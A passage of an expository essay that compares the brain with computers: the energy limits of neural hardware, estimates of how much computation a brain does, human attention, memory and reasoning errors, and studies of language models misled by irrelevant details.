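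Yudkowsky found it absurd that multiplying to about two decimal places should take 100,000 times the energy of erasing a bit. Another participant thought this part of Cannell's case was unsurprising and probably true, but argued that Cannell had confused the computation needed to *model* a synapse with the computation that the synapse contributes to thinking. If so, his calculation shows at most that nobody could simulate a brain synapse by synapse on much less than 10 watts. Thinking might not need all those multiplications.

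I think... a comparison with digital arithmetic also makes the 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules look less like a law of nature.

Carlsmith estimates that an ideal computer that used today's digital multiplier designs and dissipated only the Landauer limit for each erased bit could do about 10¹⁹ operations a second on 20 watts. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, about 800 times less than Cannell's figure. Cannell objects that Carlsmith leaves out the energy needed to move signals between the multiplier's parts, and says that at 8 bits a realistic digital design uses about as much energy as an analogue one.

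A commenter on the post *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* doubts that a brain's operations and a computer's can be compared at all. A computer's FLOP per second is the number of sums or products it can return each second when given that many pairs of numbers. A brain given 10¹⁴ pairs of numbers cannot return 10¹⁴ answers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimates that people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second. The brain does very badly by that measure and very well by Cannell's, but neither measure shows how few operations a well-designed machine would need to understand a sentence.

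### The cost of wires

A brain also uses energy to move signals. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that copy a bit from one to the next, using energy for each copy. If a copy takes 1 electronvolt, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). With less reliable copies, which use less energy, it takes about 10. Wires in real chips use similar amounts, which Cannell takes as strong evidence for the model. He estimates that the brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, each carrying around 10 bits a second, so its wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

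Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the tile model of a wire. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he describes a metal wire a tenth of a millimetre long, whose voltage an engineer raises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal could cross the wire more than a hundred times in that period, so the voltage rises everywhere at once. Copying a bit from one cell to another takes energy because the pair starts in any of four combinations (00, 01, 10 or 11) and ends in one of two (00 or 11). Neighbouring stretches of this wire never differ in voltage, so there are no combinations to eliminate and no reason to count the energy of a copy at every nanometre.

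A physicist who posts as spxtr offered a counterexample, a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long. Given a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz, the cable turns more than nine tenths of the power into heat. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, it can still carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below Cannell's lower figure. In spxtr's view, chip wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules because of ordinary engineering constraints.

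Cannell replied that his limits apply to wires small enough to fit inside a brain or a chip, and that more efficient kinds of signalling are too bulky or too slow. He also pointed out that his model's prediction of how much charge a small wire stores per metre matches the textbook calculation, which he thought could hardly be luck. One participant agreed, but suspected that the match came from the units in the formulas rather than from the tiles.

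The critics seem to have the stronger argument, since textbook electronics explains how wires lose energy without any reference to tiles. Their objection lowers the physical minimum but not the energy a real brain uses, so the brain is further from that minimum than Cannell supposed.

### Heat, size and slow parts

Cannell estimates that the brain's radius is probably about ten times larger than the physical minimum for its synapses and wiring, and at most a hundred times. He explains the extra size partly by cooling. A smaller brain would have shorter wires and so use less energy on signals, but it would also have less surface through which to lose heat. He spreads 10 watts over 0.01 square metres, or 1,000 watts per square metre, which is about as intense as sunlight on the ground. If the surface could lose this heat only by radiation, it would be hot enough to boil blood. The surface of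 a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power, cooled the same way, would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

These temperatures are a poor guide. A sphere with the volume of a brain has a surface of about 0.055 square metres, over five times what Cannell assumes, and the same formula would then put an uncooled brain well below freezing. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, made the more basic objection that brains and chips lose heat by touching something cooler, such as blood or a metal heat sink. In that case the heat flow through each unit of surface depends on the temperature difference divided by the distance the heat has to travel:

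q/A ∝ (T_S − T_E)/R

Here q is the heat flow, A the surface area, T_S the temperature of the system, T_E the temperature of the coolant and R the radius. If the radius halves, every wire is half as long, so by Cannell's own model the wiring uses half the power. The surface shrinks to a quarter, which doubles the heat through each square centimetre. But the heat has half as far to travel, so the same temperature difference can drive twice the flow through each square centimetre, and the system gets no hotter. Wentworth was not confident that this would work in practice. He added that engineers could use a much colder coolant, whereas the brain is at most about 2.5 °C warmer than its blood.

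Cannell answered that shrinking a brain shortens its wires but does not reduce the energy its synapses need, so the heat from synapses would still become four times as concentrated. He said that he had meant the radiation figures only to show how hot an uncooled brain would get, and that this part of the argument was not central. Wentworth responded that we can learn little about cooled computers from a limit on uncooled ones. Another commenter calculated that water pumped fast enough through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts of heat.

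Cannell's explanation of why neurons are slow holds up better. Energy use rises in proportion to how often the parts switch. By his estimate, a machine with the brain's synapses would use about 10 watts at the brain's top speed of about a thousand cycles a second, 10 kilowatts at a million cycles and 10 megawatts at a billion. With a fixed power supply, a designer must therefore trade memory size against speed. Cannell argues that a learner should choose a huge, slow memory because it has a lifetime of experience to store. He estimates that a person's senses deliver about a million bits a second for a billion seconds, or 10¹⁵ bits, and that 200 trillion synapses at 5 bits each hold the same amount. The match is suggestive at best, since people don't keep a recording of everything they see.

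The brain also saves energy by storing each weight at the synapse that uses it. A conventional computer stores numbers some distance from the circuits that do the arithmetic, and moving them can take far more energy than calculating with them. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, and fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much. Cannell calculates that a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, would use 300 kilowatts just to read the weights of a brain-sized network from its memory 100 times a second. A brain sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, and it has about 10,000 times as many weights as outputs.

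So a slow brain is probably a good design for an animal that can spare 10 or 20 watts for thinking, but a company with megawatts to use may reasonably choose a fast design.

### How the contest ended

Gietelink Oldenziel promised to reward contributions that advanced the debate, whoever turned out to be right. The contest drew more than a hundred technical comments, and Byrnes, spxtr, Ege Erdil and a writer called DaemonicSigil won $150 each, with part of the money coming from Cannell. Erdil had repeatedly asked both sides to say exactly where they disagreed, and was the first to suggest testing Cannell's bound on a cable. DaemonicSigil had calculated the time and energy needed to erase a bit, and concluded that reliable erasure can take less energy than Cannell assumes. A high energy barrier protects a bit from accidental flips, but a careful enough process can recover some of the energy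 used to raise the barrier.

Gietelink Oldenziel, who called himself a layman, had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view. He later became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. That seems fair. Cannell gives good reasons to think the brain is well adapted to its power supply and materials, but he has not shown that something far more efficient is physically impossible.

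Byrnes thought the answer hardly mattered for the risks from AI. If a machine as capable as a person used 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the power of a brain, its electricity would cost $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Byrnes noted that this was still less than his local minimum wage. He expected the world to run short of chips long before it ran short of electricity to run them. Cannell largely agreed, but pointed out that robots have to carry their power supply, and that the world's entire power production, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million such machines. He himself was interested in what the limits mean for the pace of AI progress.

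### How much computing does a brain do?

A developer who wants to match the brain may care less about its distance from the Landauer limit than about how large a computer to buy. Moravec tried to work this out from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres run from each retina to the brain, and Moravec took each of them to report an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so a computer could do the retina's job with

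1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴. As a check, Moravec considered Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that computing power. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but no one had measured that fraction, so the check is weak.

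Moravec predicted that machines with this much power would cost around $1,000 in the 2020s. According to Carlsmith, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The hardware forecast was therefore not far off, although nobody had a program that could make such a chip do everything a person can.

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when something expected fails to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is that artificial networks that predict the retina's output more accurately would need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith also thinks it is unclear how to scale up from the retina to the brain, which is a thousand to a million times larger depending on whether one compares mass, neurons,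 synapses or energy use.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. He relies most on the one he calls mechanistic, which estimates how much computation would reproduce the signals that cells send each other. It assumes that processes inside a cell matter only if they change those signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks that a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. He allows 1 FLOP per spike for a simple model of its effect, and up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. His separate estimate for the computation that determines whether each neuron fires falls in the same range. He expects learning to fit within it too, though he is less sure of that. Other chemical signals and supporting cells may matter a great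 deal to how the brain works, but he doubts that they would add much to the total, because most of them act slowly or over wide areas.

Carlsmith's functional method, like Moravec's, takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computation to the whole brain. Besides the retina, he uses the visual cortex, which he compares with a network that classifies an image in about 10⁹ FLOP. At ten images a second, the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith then guesses that classifying images takes up 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and that a network as good as a person would need 100 times the computation. He describes these guesses as "very made-up".

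The limit method uses Landauer's principle to set an upper bound. Carlsmith thinks that if the brain can't erase more than 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, a computer probably needs no more than that many FLOP per second to match it. He isn't certain, because a brain need not erase a bit for every FLOP a computer would use. Finally, the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as a step through a network, then used supercomputers' ratio of FLOP to such steps to estimate that matching the brain takes 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single graphics chip, the V100, and got 10¹⁴ or less.

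| Method | Starting point | Whole brain, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina scaling | 10⁹ instructions per second for a retina | 10¹⁴ instructions |
| Mechanistic | 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Functional, retina networks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for a retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Functional, visual cortex | 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to classify images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
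| Limit | 20 watts at the Landauer limit | At most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons | 10¹⁴ or less, up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ lies near the middle of this spread, and he gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹. He warns in Open Philanthropy's full report that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates. Several of the methods also depend on the same counts of neurons and synapses, so they are not fully independent.

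### How complicated is one neuron?

A result from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem suggests that the mechanistic estimates could be much too low. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) fed rich patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict the model's output from the same input. They needed a network seven layers deep to imitate the model accurately. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, summarises the published 2021 version as needing five to eight layers and about 1,000 artificial neurons, while ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, gives 600 to 900 neurons.

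Carlsmith calculates that if every neuron in the brain needs a network like this, matching a brain could take around 10²¹ FLOP per second, a million times his central estimate.

There are several reasons to doubt that it would. The networks imitated a simulated neuron rather than a recording from a living one, so they had to reproduce everything in the simulation, whether or not it was needed. ELSC says that researchers still have to find out which of these abilities the brain uses. Neurons are noisy and many seem to do overlapping jobs, so a model that captures the exact timing of each one may include a lot of detail that doesn't affect what the person thinks or does. Carlsmith adds that the same method would overestimate how much computation ordinary computers do. Simulating the physics of every transistor in a pocket calculator would take a far more powerful machine than the calculator,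 even though the calculator does its sums with a few simple operations.

The imitating network may be large partly because artificial neurons are bad at copying real ones, just as it would presumably take many real neurons to multiply two numbers as exactly as one artificial neuron does. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than the reasons for going above it. The Beniaguev result is good evidence that a neuron can do more than add up its inputs, but weak evidence that a thinking machine would have to copy everything a neuron does.

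### Comparison with a 2026 chip

NVIDIA's Rubin chip, which went into full production in 2026, can do 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, four times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. With 8-bit numbers, the precision Cannell assumes for synapses, it can do more than four times as many. At 16 bits, reaching the top of Carlsmith's main range would take 25 chips, and reaching the 10²¹ FLOP per second that the Beniaguev result might imply would take 250,000.

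NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 of these chips, so each chip accounts for about 2.5 kilowatts, as much as 125 brains use. At that rate, even 250,000 chips would need only about 625 megawatts, less than the capacity of the New Carlisle site.

Whether the chip or the brain does more computing per joule depends on which estimate of the brain's computing speed is right. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain is about 30 times as efficient as the chip. At 10¹⁷ it is about 3,000 times as efficient, and at 10¹³ the chip is three times as efficient as the brain. These figures assume the chip runs at its maximum speed, which real programs seldom reach.

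Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes for a brain. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 350 chips to hold that much, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic. Brain simulations have already run into this problem. Open Philanthropy reports that Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all the synaptic weights in a large simulation, so he had to recompute the simulated brain's connections at every time step instead.

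Reading the memory also takes time. A Rubin chip can read 19.2 terabytes a second, so it needs about 15 milliseconds to read its entire memory. A brain-sized network spread over 350 chips could therefore use all its parameters only about 67 times a second, which is no faster than the brain's hundred or so sequential steps a second. Language models avoid much of this delay because they use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and because a chip can read a parameter once and apply it to many users' requests at the same time.

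## Experiments on attention, speed of thought and reasoning errors

Physics can put bounds on what a brain's hardware could do, but psychologists can measure how quickly people think and how many mistakes they make. They have often found that people use very little of what reaches their eyes, lose track of what they are doing and get short probability problems wrong. Some researchers see these results as evidence of bad design, while others see sensible compromises in a brain that has to do many things in little time.

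### Ten bits per second

A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. In the game Twenty Questions, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one thing from about a million (2²⁰), and a player needs a few seconds to think of it, so the player's imagination runs at 10 bits per second or less. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) opens with this example and reviews almost a century of such measurements.

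Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, and at five letters to a word it makes ten keystrokes a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, which suggests about five bits per keystroke, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each letter carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is then

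2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't affect the copy. Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Slow fingers might explain the result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats in which people take in information before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. Tommy Cherry studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds in a record solve. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. In a memory sport called Speed Cards, the 2018 record holder studied a shuffled pack for 12.74 seconds and recalled its order several minutes later. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the record holder's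 rate was nearly 18 bits per second.

Ten bits per second is a round number for a fairly wide range. The review's list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Speech is 39, although that figure still includes some of the redundancy in language. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower laboratory estimate of 3 to 4 bits per second for the capacity to control one's own attention, based on an experiment that varied how uncertain a display was and how long people saw it.

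All of these rates are far below what the senses can deliver. A single cone, one of the cells that detect colour in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has about 6 million cones. Together they could send 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times what the typist uses. The eye takes in somewhat less information than this, because the figure is a capacity and neighbouring cones usually receive nearly the same light. The million fibres of the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second, so the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold. The optic nerve's capacity is still about ten million times the typist's rate.

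The rate measures how much information an observer gets from a person's choices, not how much thinking went into them. A chess player who picks one of 30 legal moves after three minutes produces about five bits, or less than 0.03 bits per second. A typist's rate is much higher, but that doesn't mean the typist is thinking more.

By the same calculation, a language model writing 100 tokens a second, at about four letters per token, would score around 400 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's measurements support the claim that a machine that matched people in quality could be much faster than them. Zheng and Meister also expect machines to excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power keeps doubling. The measurements don't support that prediction, because a fast writer can be wrong.

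### Movement, and the two brains

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He expected "a vastly higher bit rate" if those were included, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

His objection has older support. The standard way of measuring information in movement comes from the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in the 1950s had people move an arm back and forth between small targets and got 10 to 12 bits per second. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) argues that this method systematically underestimates what the human motor system can do, because it is unsuited to skilled movement, which probably contains the most information. Zheng and Meister accept that they cannot score dancing,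 because their method needs a task with a criterion of success to tell which differences in behaviour matter.

They explain the contrast by dividing the brain's work in two. The "outer brain" handles the senses and muscles, processing millions of signals in parallel. The "inner brain" combines the few bits that matter at the moment with memories and goals, and decides what to do. On this view, Sauerbrei is describing the outer brain. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) also interprets the 10 bits as a rate for task-relevant information, and notes that much of the complexity of behaviour can come from the structure of the body, lower-level neural control and feedback from the senses. If this is right, an AI that does office work is competing with the slow inner brain, while a robot that clears tables also has to compete with the fast outer brain.

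Zheng and Meister cannot explain why the inner brain is so slow. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. They doubt Bostrom's suggestion that brains need several noisy neurons to carry one bit reliably, because one fibre in the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond. They also find few spare copies of neurons. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead involved in planning, has enough neurons for about 5,000 fruit flies.

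The inner brain nevertheless does one thing at a time. Someone faced with two tasks at once has to delay the second, even if both are easy. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, and guests at a party can follow only one conversation, though following more would be useful. One proposed explanation is that abstract thought may have inherited this limit from the earliest nervous systems, which probably steered animals towards food. An animal can only be in one place, so it never needed to consider several routes at once.

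Another possibility is that the neurons are used to switch between tasks. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Markus Meister gives the example of a driver whose eyes move between the road, the mirrors and the speedometer, each of which requires a different 10 bits of information. Reconfiguring the brain every few hundred milliseconds might take a lot of circuitry. Most experiments would not detect this switching because they have people or animals repeat one simple task.

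Neither explanation has much direct evidence. But if neurons are as capable as Zheng and Meister believe, the bottleneck comes from how the brain is organised, and engineers have no reason to copy it. A chess program can already examine many positions in parallel.

Their estimate also implies that the brain has far more storage than it needs. At 10 bits per second, someone who learned without sleep for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the synapses at up to 50,000 gigabytes. They suggest that this spare capacity would let the brain store information inefficiently. Cannell found a close match between storage and experience only because he counted everything the senses deliver. The amount the brain needs to store could lie anywhere between these two estimates. People may store a good deal that they can't report, such as how to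 balance on a bicycle, and Zheng and Meister count only what people can recall or act on in a test.

### Four things in mind

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and use over a few seconds. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can remember about seven chunks. A chunk is a group of items that someone treats as one, so the letters FBICIA make six chunks for a person who sees only letters but two for someone who recognises the FBI and the CIA. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) reviewed many kinds of data and concluded that the real limit is three to five chunks.

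A common test shows people a few objects, hides them, and then shows either the same display or one with a single change. The estimate of capacity is

K = N × (H − F)

where N is the number of objects, H is the share of real changes that the person notices, and F is the share of unchanged displays that the person wrongly calls changed. Someone who sees six objects, notices 70% of the changes and raises a false alarm 20% of the time has a capacity of 6 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 3.

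The limit on working memory seems to apply mainly to remembering how things go together. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing one they hadn't seen. They remembered the words but lost track of which was which. A computer that stores each item at its own address doesn't have this problem, and a language model can have hundreds of thousands of tokens of text available at once.

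People often get round the limit by looking again. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Memory Use*, asked volunteers to copy a pattern of six tilted bars on a computer. The pattern was visible only while the cursor was over it, but volunteers could return to it as often as they liked. They copied an average of 1.4 bars per visit, and 1.6 when the cursor had further to travel. With no time limit, volunteers with a larger measured capacity did not copy more bars at a time. In a second experiment with a time limit, the volunteers with a larger capacity were more consistent from one visit to the next. The participants were young adults doing a very simple task, but the result fits the everyday experience that people write things down.

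### Lapses, wandering and switching

Attention also declines over time. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They had to report these double jumps for two hours, and their performance dropped noticeably within the first half hour. Other researchers have found the same decline in many long, monotonous tasks, which are among the easiest to automate.

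People's minds often wander in everyday life. Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010), in *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, used an iPhone app to contact 2,250 adults at random moments and ask what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else. Participants' minds were wandering in 46.9% of the samples, a considerably higher rate than laboratory experiments usually find. The rate was at least 30% during every activity except making love.

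The study measured how often people's thoughts left the activity and how they felt, but not how well they performed, so it doesn't show that half of all thinking time is wasted. Someone who plans a difficult conversation while washing up counts as wandering, even if they still get the dishes clean. Later work has also qualified the title's claim that a wandering mind is an unhappy one. Killingsworth and Gilbert found that people were less happy when their minds wandered, but they asked whether thoughts were pleasant only during wandering, not when people were focused on the activity. In *When Is a Wandering Mind Unhappy?*, Gross, Raynes and colleagues (2024) asked 337 students about the tone of their thoughts in both states, and found that tone accounted for much of the difference in mood.

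Deliberately changing tasks also impairs performance. In a 1995 experiment, Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed people pairs such as "G7" and had them judge either the letter (vowel or consonant) or the digit (odd or even), changing tasks on every second trial. People were slower and less accurate just after a change. Extra time to prepare reduced the delay but did not remove it, even though everyone knew when the change was coming. The delay was a fraction of a second, but returning to a half-written report after a phone call can take much longer because the writer has to rebuild their train of thought.

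### What wandering and forgetting might be for

Hard thought adds only about 5% to the brain's energy use, so the brain would save very little energy by wandering. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, note that when a person concentrates, the regions needed for the task use more energy and some others use less. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025) calculates that 5% of the brain's energy is about 1% of the body's, and reports that professional chess players don't use significantly more energy during a match than while sitting still.

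The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey thinks even a 5% rise in the brain's energy use during concentration may have mattered when food was scarce. He told Quanta Magazine that twenty days of constant concentration would use an extra day's worth of the brain's energy. He thinks mental fatigue evolved to prevent this.

*Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* argues instead that if neurons use nearly the same energy whatever a person is doing, it makes sense to spend idle moments on something that might be useful later. Curiosity then needs no special justification in terms of energy, although exploring may still expose an animal to predators. The same reasoning applies to daydreams. Killingsworth and Gilbert themselves credit the ability to think about absent things with allowing people to learn, reason and plan. The review explains why daydreaming takes little extra energy, but that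 is true even during an exam, when daydreaming doesn't help the student. It therefore doesn't show that people daydream at the right times or by the right amount.

*The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (Richards and Frankland, 2017) makes a more specific case for forgetting. It argues that the purpose of memory is to help an animal make good decisions, and that keeping everything would get in the way. Old memories can be out of date, and an animal that remembers too firmly where food was last month will be slow to learn where it is now. Detailed memories also encourage overfitting, the machine-learning term for fitting the incidental details of past examples so closely that the learner does badly on new ones. A child bitten by a brown dog in a park needs to learn something about dogs, but the dog's colour probably doesn't matter.

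Experiments on animals show that brains actively forget things they could have remembered for longer. Mice normally recognise a familiar object one day after training but not after three. When researchers blocked a protein called Rac1, which helps to dismantle connections between neurons, the mice still recognised the object after five days. In rats, a drug that kept certain receptors in place at the synapse preserved a memory that would otherwise have faded within a day.

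That makes it more likely that forgetting is useful, though cells might clear old connections for other reasons, such as saving space. The human evidence is thin. Richards and Frankland describe Patient S., whom the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied. He could forget things only by deliberate effort, and he had trouble generalising from one occasion to another. But he was a single, unusual case, and his memory may not have caused the difficulty.

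A machine doesn't have to make this trade in the same form, because it can keep a complete record on a disk, learn general patterns in its parameters, and search the record when it needs a detail. It still has to recognise when a detail it finds, such as an old address, is out of date.

### Two classic errors

From the late 1960s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected evidence that people often reason badly even about things they attend to. In one of their problems, a taxi is involved in an accident at night in a city where 85% of taxis are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the taxi was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The task is to estimate how likely it is that the taxi was Blue.

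Most people answer about 80%. But suppose there are 100 such accidents, involving taxis in the same proportions as in the city:

- 15 taxis are Blue, and the witness calls 12 of them Blue.
- 85 taxis are Green, and the witness mistakenly calls 17 of them Blue.

The witness says "Blue" 29 times and is right 12 of those times, so the probability is 12/29, or about 41%. The taxi is still more likely to have been Green. People who answer 80% ignore the base rate, which is how common each colour of taxi is.

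Kahneman and Tversky attributed the error to heuristics, quick rules that usually work but go wrong in predictable ways. People set aside a statistic about the number of taxis because it seems irrelevant to this accident. In another version of the problem, with the same mathematics, the two companies were the same size but Green taxis caused 85% of the accidents. People made more use of this figure because it suggested that Green drivers were careless.

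Anchoring is another of their examples. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, secretly rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Then they asked for an estimate. The median was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65, even though both groups could see that the number came from a wheel.

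The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that such errors are due more to the problems than to the people solving them. Percentages are a recent invention, and our ancestors learned how common things were by meeting them one by one, so counts of cases, like the 12 and 17 above, should be easier to use. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested this in 1995 with fifteen similar problems. People reasoned correctly 16% of the time when given percentages and 46% of the time when given counts. Gigerenzer also objects to treating one formula as the only correct answer. A real juror would want to know whether Green and Blue taxis were equally common on that street at that hour, and the city-wide figure may be a poor guide.

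The threefold improvement from a change of wording suggests that people have some capacity for this kind of reasoning. But more than half of the answers were still wrong with the easier format, and doctors and jurors often receive their evidence as percentages. A mind that needs information in one particular form is less capable than one that can use any form, and a computer can easily convert percentages into counts.

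### When a rough answer is good enough

A third position is that people do make these errors, but that a perfect reasoner with the same limits would make many of them too. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) judge a way of thinking by the value of the decisions it leads to, minus the value of the time and mental effort it uses. The best strategy by this measure usually stops before reaching the exact answer. Lieder and Griffiths argue that models built on this principle can reconcile people's most impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality.

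Anchoring shows how it works. Suppose that someone starts from the number on the wheel and adjusts it step by step, using whatever they know about Africa and the United Nations. To make up some figures, let the anchor be 40 points away from the best estimate this person could ever reach, and let each step of thought remove half of the remaining gap. If each point of error costs 1 unit and each step costs c, the total cost after n steps is

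40/2ⁿ + c × n

With c = 3, a step is worthwhile only if it removes more than 3 points of error. The first three steps remove 20, 10 and 5 points, but a fourth would remove only 2.5, so the person should stop with an estimate 5 points too close to the anchor. More thought would have left the person worse off overall, although an observer who knew the right answer would call the remaining error a bias.

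Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues developed a more realistic model of anchoring, in which the mind tries random changes to its current estimate and tends to keep those that seem more plausible. If the model is right, people under time pressure should stay closer to the anchor, and rewards for accuracy should move them further from it. Kahneman and Tversky found that payment did not reduce anchoring in the wheel experiment, but later experiments by Joseph Simmons and colleagues found that payment did help when people knew in which direction to adjust.

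Such predictions matter because, without them, a theorist could make nearly any mistake look optimal by finding a suitable downside to thinking. Theorists also have to identify this downside. It can hardly be energy use if hard thinking uses only 5% more energy than rest. The bottleneck that Zheng and Meister describe is a better candidate, because a person who can pursue only one line of thought at a time has to give up all others in the meantime.

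### When thinking is cheap

Unlike a person, a machine can run many lines of thought at once, so one problem need not wait for another. But its energy use rises with the work it does, while a brain's is nearly fixed. A language model that reasons for twice as long needs roughly twice the computing, so longer reasoning is worthwhile only if the better answer is worth more than the extra computing.

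In the made-up example, if a step of thought takes 0.3 units of effort instead of 3, seven steps are worth taking. The remaining error falls from 5 points to about 0.3, and the total effort falls from 9 units to 2.1. So if human biases come from saving effort, a machine that needs less effort per step should have smaller biases, even without a cleverer method. It would still have to limit its effort, because problems such as planning a city's traffic can use up any amount of calculation.

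The benefit of longer thought depends on each step bringing the estimate closer to the truth. If a reasoner has a false belief about the problem, or keeps returning to an irrelevant detail, thinking for longer may only make it more confident in the wrong answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found this in language models when they added distracting details to simple questions. One question was how many pieces of fruit there are, given an apple and an orange and a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious. The answer is two. On tasks like this, Anthropic's Claude models of the time did worse the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better, but tended to apply a memorised solution when a problem resembled a famous one.

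### Distraction and bias in language models

Several other studies have added irrelevant text to problems that models could otherwise solve. *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper from Apple, did this with school-level arithmetic. In one problem a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted five. Sentences like this reduced accuracy by as much as 65%, although the strongest models lost much less.

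*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) went further and searched automatically for sentences that would mislead a model on any mathematics problem. Adding the sentence that cats sleep for most of their lives to the end of a problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The error rate can still be low if the model seldom makes mistakes, but few people would get a sum wrong because of an irrelevant sentence like this.

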